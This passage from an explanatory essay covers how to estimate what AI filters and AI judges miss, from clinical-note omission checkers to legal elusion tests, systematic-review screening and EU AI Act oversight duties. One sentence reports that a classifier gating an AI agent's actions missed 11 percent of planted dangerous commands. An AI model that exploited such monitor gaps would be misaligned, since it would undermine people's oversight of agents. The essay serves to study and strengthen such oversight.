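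A company that can't afford to have doctors check every note may use another AI model instead. To test how well this works, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single planted error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. They then tried eight versions of an AI judge that read the transcript and the note together to look for problems.

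When the judges were given both notes in a pair, they rated the flawed one lower in 79 to 94 percent of cases (counting ties as half) if it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent if it lacked a fact. Guessing would give 50 percent. When they were given a single note, as they would be in practice, none of the eight judges could usefully separate notes with omissions from complete ones. Repeated votes, different wording and automatic prompt improvement did not fix this. Judges from a second family of models had the same weakness, although one version did somewhat better on single notes.

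Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing to examine. They got better results by having it list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A multi-step version flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Listing facts made the notes worse in the experiment by Asgari and colleagues. It may have helped here because the checker uses the list only to look for gaps in an existing note, so a fact missing from the list can make the checker overlook an omission but doesn't remove anything from the note.

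If a clinic produced 1,000 notes and 150 lacked an important fact, the better of the two methods would flag about 55 of those 150, along with about 53 complete notes. The other 95 flawed notes would get no flag. If doctors then read unflagged notes less carefully, as clinicians sometimes do when software raises no alert, they could miss omissions they would otherwise have caught, which would offset some of the checker's benefit.

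Even these results warrant caution. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, and the team built its test by listing facts, which could favour a checker that does the same. In the team's defence, an unrelated fact-listing recipe performed about as well in the paired comparisons. A doctor also reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and sided with the team's method every time, though the doctor was also an author of the study. When the team tried the checkers on real notes from commercial scribes, the thresholds from the test no longer worked, and the team had to change them.

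Both methods also failed when a fact left out of one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section omitted a finding that the diagnosis mentioned. This may be a less serious weakness, since someone who read the whole note could still find the fact.

Lin and colleagues trained software on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary. The software picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. Clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from this method, compared with 3.3 from one that used a language model to judge importance. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents, so a hospital could check every summary before a doctor reads it.

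The reviewers judged only the omissions that the two methods suggested, so the comparison shows which method found more, but not what share of all omissions either found. The software also learns what is important from what clinicians wrote in the past. If they rarely recorded who would be at home after a discharge, the software will give the son's trip a low score, and the doctor deciding whether to send his mother home won't be warned that the summary left out the trip.

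## Estimating what a filter missed by sampling the cases it cleared

A hospital that checks its AI summaries with a second program can count the omissions the program flags, but it can't tell from that count how many the program missed.

In the example of 100,000 cases, reviewers read the 10,410 that the filter flags and find 414 problems. Of the 89,590 cases the filter clears, 40 are problems. If 4,000 of the cleared cases were problems instead, the reviewers would still have the same queue, make the same decisions and leave the same records, so no analysis of those records could show whether the filter had missed 40 problems or 4,000.

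*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which lawyers and paralegals used search terms to look for documents about a train accident. They searched until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had 20 percent. Of the documents they retrieved, 79 percent were relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake a high share of relevant results for a sign that they have missed little.

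Retraining the filter on reviewed cases may not help. Suppose 30 of the 40 cleared problems are a new kind of insurance fraud that the filter classifies as ordinary. Reviewers never receive these claims, so the new training data contain no examples of it. The retrained filter may get better at recognising familiar frauds but still clear the new one. If the company also uses cleared claims as examples of honest ones, it trains the filter to treat the new fraud as honest. Testing the filter on reviewed claims kept out of training won't expose the gap, because the old filter selected those claims for review too. The retrained filter might still catch the new fraud if it resembles a familiar one, but the company couldn't count on that.

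### What an empty sample can rule out

The most direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of the cleared cases. The share of problems in the sample is an estimate of the elusion rate, from which the company can calculate the filter's recall (its sensitivity):

recall = F / (F + e × C)

Here F is the number of problems the filter caught, e is the elusion rate and C is the number of cleared cases. In the example, e is 40 out of 89,590, or about 0.045 percent, and recall is 460 / (460 + 40), or 92 percent.

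Such a low elusion rate is hard to estimate because a random sample of 1,000 cleared cases will contain no problems about 64 percent of the time. The table shows what a company would conclude from each likely result if it knew that the filter had caught 460 problems.

| Problems in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity | Sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
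| 0 | 64% | 0 | 100% | 63% |
| 1 | 29% | 90 | 84% | 52% |
| 2 | 6% | 179 | 72% | 45% |

None of these estimates is close to the true 92 percent, because each problem in the sample stands for about 90 in the whole set.

The 63 percent in the last column comes from the *rule of three*. If a share p of the cleared cases are problems, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set this chance to 5 percent and take logarithms:

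n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a sample of 1,000 cases turns up no problems, p could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 269 of the 89,590 cleared cases. A filter that caught 460 problems and missed 269 would have a sensitivity of 63 percent, so finding no problems in a sample of 1,000 can't distinguish a perfect filter from one that misses more than a third of all problems.

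The same rule gives the sample size needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one problem. At an elusion rate of 0.045 percent, reviewers would need to sample about 6,700 cases, or closer to 6,500 given that they never draw the same case twice. That is almost two-thirds of their normal queue. A sample of 6,700 would contain three problems on average, and if reviewers found three, the 90 percent confidence interval for the filter's sensitivity would still be roughly 82 to 98 percent.

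A company that handles 100,000 cases a week could spread the work by reading 500 cleared cases each week and combining the results after three months. This works only if the filter and the cases stay much the same throughout. If the company retrains the filter or changes its threshold in week six, it has two smaller samples from two different filters.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have more experience with this problem than most users of filters. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, and software often decides which of a million emails a lawyer will read. The other side wants to know what the software set aside, so lawyers check a random sample of those documents in what they call an elusion test.

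A low elusion rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many relevant documents the review found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* compares two reviews that each set aside 100,000 documents. In both, lawyers find five relevant documents in a sample of 383, which suggests that between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents remain among those set aside. Recall is between 91 and 99 percent for the review that had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but it could be as low as 57 percent for the one that had found only 4,000.

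Grossman and Cormack illustrate this with a review that labels every document irrelevant. If 1 percent of the documents are relevant, its elusion rate is 1 percent, which sounds excellent even though the review found none of them. In the 100,000-case example, a filter that cleared every case would have an elusion rate of just 0.5 percent.

The ACEDS article recommends choosing the lowest acceptable recall first, then calculating the sample size from it. To show that its filter's sensitivity is at least 75 percent, the company in the 100,000-case example must show that the filter missed at most 153 problems, an elusion rate of 0.17 percent. By the rule of three, a sample of about 1,750 cleared cases with no problems in it would be enough. But the actual filter, with its 92 percent sensitivity, would fail this test more than half the time, because the sample would include at least one of the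 40 problems it missed. A sample of 3,700 that allows up to two problems gives about the same assurance, and the filter would pass roughly three times in four.

Many lawyers instead use a standard sample of about 2,400 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percent. Grossman and Cormack explain that this means 2 percent of the whole pile, not of the relevant documents in it. For the 89,590 cleared cases, the margin would be about 1,800 problems, more than three times the 500 among all 100,000 cases. The real margin is smaller when problems are rare, but nobody can calculate it until they have read the sample.

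A test of the set-aside documents also leaves out the problems that reviewers miss. In the example, reviewers find 414 of the 460 problems that reach them. If an elusion test correctly estimated the filter's 40 misses, the company might calculate a recall of 414 / 454, or 91 percent, although the filter and reviewers together find only 414 of all 500 problems, or 83 percent. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall this way, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have read.

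Courts can make a similar mistake. In a 2013 case about hip implants, the judge concluded that the software-assisted process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". According to Grossman and Cormack, the initial keyword search had an estimated recall of about 60 percent, and the whole process must have had a much lower one.

They propose a combined sample of 2,400 documents: 400 that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software set aside. This split suits lawsuits where reviewers wrongly reject a substantial share of documents. In the 100,000-case example, only 46 of the 9,996 cases that reviewers reject are real problems, so a sample of 400 of them would contain about two.

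Review software can do much of this arithmetic. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the documentation for a widely used program, recommends a test that estimates recall from a sample of all documents, rather than one that samples only low-ranked, unread documents. It also says that regulators often ask for the recall estimate.

### Who labels the sample

All these calculations are correct only if the people who read the sample label it correctly. Grossman and Cormack cite studies in which human reviewers found 50 to 59 percent of relevant documents on average. If reviewers detect 60 percent of the problems they read, finding none in a sample of 1,000 cleared cases means the filter could have missed up to about 450 problems instead of 269, and its sensitivity could be as low as 51 percent.

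Labelling harmless cases as problems can distort the estimate even more when problems are rare. Suppose the readers catch every real problem but also wrongly label one harmless case in 1,000 as a problem. Across all the cleared cases, that adds about 90 false problems to the 40 real ones, and the filter's estimated sensitivity falls from 92 to 78 percent. A second expert can correct this with little work by checking the few cases that the readers labelled as problems. Finding problems that the readers overlooked takes much more work, because somebody has to read the rest of the sample again.

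Grossman and Cormack also want the readers to work blind. Someone who knows that the software cleared every document in a batch expects to find nothing and may read less carefully. The organisers should mix the cleared documents with others and hide the earlier decisions. Otherwise, knowing that the software cleared a document can influence the people testing the software, as missing marks influenced the mammogram readers.

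### When to stop reading

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they write a systematic review, which aims to include every relevant study on a question. They may start with thousands of titles and abstracts, of which perhaps 50 meet their criteria. Often, software ranks the papers, people read the top ones, and the software updates its ranking after each batch. When the team stops reading, the unread papers are the cleared cases.

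A simple rule is to stop after a fixed number of batches. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) points out that this makes the amount of reading predictable but doesn't adapt to how common or difficult the relevant documents are. Another rule, based on the standard legal sample, is to stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found, so a team with 500 relevant documents would stop at 2,999. The formula doesn't include the size of the collection, although the same number of documents is a much smaller share of two million than of 20,000.

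A team could instead label a random sample at the start, then read the ranked papers until it has found 95 percent of the relevant ones in that sample. If 1 percent of papers are relevant, the team needs a sample of about 2,000 to get 20 relevant ones. Finding 19 of the 20 meets the target, but even without a stopping rule, that result is compatible with a true recall of about 75 percent. The rule is also circular, as *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes it, because the team needs an estimate to decide when to stop but must stop to have the estimate. A team that keeps checking and stops the first time the estimate reaches 95 percent will tend to stop when luck has made it too high.

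*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a statistical method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. It offers two rules for deciding when to stop reviewing. The optimistic rule uses the best estimate of the total number of relevant papers, and the conservative rule uses the upper end of its confidence interval. If a team has found 100 relevant papers, and the best estimate of the total is 104 with an upper end of 125, the optimistic rule puts recall at 96 percent and the team can stop. The conservative rule puts recall at 80 percent, so the team has to keep reading. The conservative rule is safer, but it still depends on the statistical model describing reasonably well how the papers were found.

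### Language models that screen research papers

Researchers now also use large language models to screen titles and abstracts. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models with human reviewers on five reviews, each with 20 to 70 eligible studies. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90 to 100 percent of the relevant studies at that stage and would have spared people from reading about 62 to 97 percent of the records. Qwen 2.5 would have spared them more reading but kept only 77 to 89 percent of the relevant studies.

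Even perfect recall is uncertain when there are few studies to find. A model that finds all 20 eligible studies in a review could have a true recall of about 86 percent on similar studies, and one that finds all 70 could have a true recall of about 96 percent. The same uncertainty applies to *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, which reports perfect sensitivity for the studies that reviewers finally included. The models achieved this partly by letting through many irrelevant papers, which was reasonable because missing a study is usually worse than reading an extra abstract.

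A model's results can differ sharply between reviews. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), several models found most of the 63 included studies in a set of 821 abstracts, though with many false positives. In a set of 7,741 abstracts with 71 included studies, most models were good at rejecting irrelevant papers but struggled to find the relevant ones. People most want a filter for large sets with few relevant papers, and the second set is closer to that. A team that tested a model only on the first set could badly overestimate how well it would do on the second.

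Newer models may do better. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* notes that most published studies have tested outdated models. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026) evaluated more recent ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*. However, they used only 165 articles from one review, so their results are imprecise however good the models are.

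These evaluations also usually treat human decisions as correct. For example, *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2025) measured four models' sensitivity against conventional screening. In that comparison, a relevant study that both the human screeners and the model overlooked wouldn't count as a miss, and one that only the model found would count as a false alarm.

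A team can check a model on the team's own review by reading a sample of the papers the model rejected, but this uses up some of the time the model saved. Suppose a model passes 120 of 4,000 papers and people confirm that 20 of them are relevant. The team then reads 1,000 of the 3,880 rejected papers, more than a quarter, and finds no relevant ones. The model could still have missed about ten relevant papers, which would put its recall at 67 percent.

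### Finding misses with less reading

Reviewers find more misses if they sample more heavily from cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 9,590 of the cleared cases are in this band and contain 32 of the 40 problems, while the other 80,000 contain eight. If reviewers read 800 cases from the band and 200 from the rest, they have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one problem, compared with 36 percent for a simple random sample of 1,000 cleared cases. To estimate the total number of misses, they count each problem found in the band as about 12 and each one found elsewhere as 400.

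This method depends on the filter's scores being a good guide to where its misses are. If all 40 problems scored far below the threshold, the same sample would include none of them about 90 percent of the time. Even then, finding no problems in 200 of the 80,000 low-scoring cases would leave room for up to about 1,200 misses there. The pill advertisement with unfamiliar emoji could have scored that low. Poor confidence scores are a particular concern with language models. The OLIVER study found that their calibration was limited, so high confidence was not always a good sign that the model was right.

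A company can also estimate its filter's sensitivity by planting known problems, which doesn't require reading any cleared cases. If it puts 100 realistic fraudulent claims through the filter and 92 are flagged, it can estimate the sensitivity at 85 to 96 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a classifier missed 11 percent of planted dangerous commands when deciding which of an AI agent's actions needed a user's approval.

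Planted cases must resemble the real problems in kind and difficulty. A company that copies frauds it has already caught will mostly test the filter on frauds the filter can recognise. Inventing harder ones helps, but nobody can plant a kind of fraud they haven't thought of. The company also has to remove the planted claims afterwards, so that it doesn't pay them or use them to train the next version of the filter.

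Comparing the filter with a separate method of detection can also reveal misses. An insurer might learn of 50 frauds from tip-offs and find that its filter had flagged 40 of them, which suggests a sensitivity of 80 percent. Cancers found between screening rounds can provide a similar check on mammography software.

*Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with an established search filter for finding randomised trials. With two such methods, researchers can estimate how many trials both missed. Suppose the filter finds 900 trials, the model finds 920, and 880 appear in both sets. If the methods miss trials independently, the total is about 900 × 920 / 880, or 941. Together the two methods found 940, so they missed about one.

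The two methods are usually not independent. A trial with a badly written abstract may escape both, and a fraud that leaves no trace in the paperwork may not produce a tip-off either. The estimate then overstates how much each method catches. Grossman and Cormack describe a way to compare two document reviews that avoids assuming independence by also sampling the documents both reviews rejected. This brings back the problem of finding rare cases in a very large set, though the set is smaller than before.

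### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

Suppose a recruiter receives 30 job applications that software has chosen from 600, with a notice about automation bias at the top of the screen. The notice may make her read the 30 more sceptically, but it can't help her judge the other 570. It seems fair to read the text as treating the shortlist itself as an output, which she relies on by interviewing nobody else. But knowing this doesn't show her who is missing from the shortlist.

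Other parts of the Article seem more useful for withheld cases. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the software starts rejecting good applicants, the recruiter can't detect this from the shortlist alone. She must also be able to override or reverse the system's output, which is hard to do for an application she can't open. These duties arguably require access to the rejected applications, or at least a sample of them. But the Article doesn't mention sampling, and it limits the duties to what is "appropriate and proportionate".

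Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers may try to meet the awareness duty by just adding a notice. They argue that the measures have to work, because the Article requires effective oversight. The Act explicitly places this duty on providers, although employers control workload and other conditions that contribute to automation bias. Employers must separately assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

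Proving a breach would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows bias, and suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in when people made their decisions. This method can't be used for applications that the software withheld, because no person made a decision on them.

An employer can partly check a hiring filter without opening any rejected applications, by using totals to compare selection rates between groups. In one example, software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent benchmark that the provider had set. However, this comparison wouldn't reveal software that rejected good applicants of both sexes equally often, and numbers this small are weak evidence of unfairness.

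Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template would be a good place to require providers to sample cleared cases. The Act also requires technical documentation to state a system's expected accuracy, but a filter for rare problems can have high overall accuracy even if it clears every case.

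Some filters may be exempt from these duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts certain systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task" if they pose no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this assessment itself. A filter that decides whose application a recruiter reads clearly affects the outcome, but a provider might describe it as preparation for a human decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the exemptions narrowly. The Commission was still consulting on that draft in July 2026.

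Article 14 is not yet binding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists a transitional deadline in August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.
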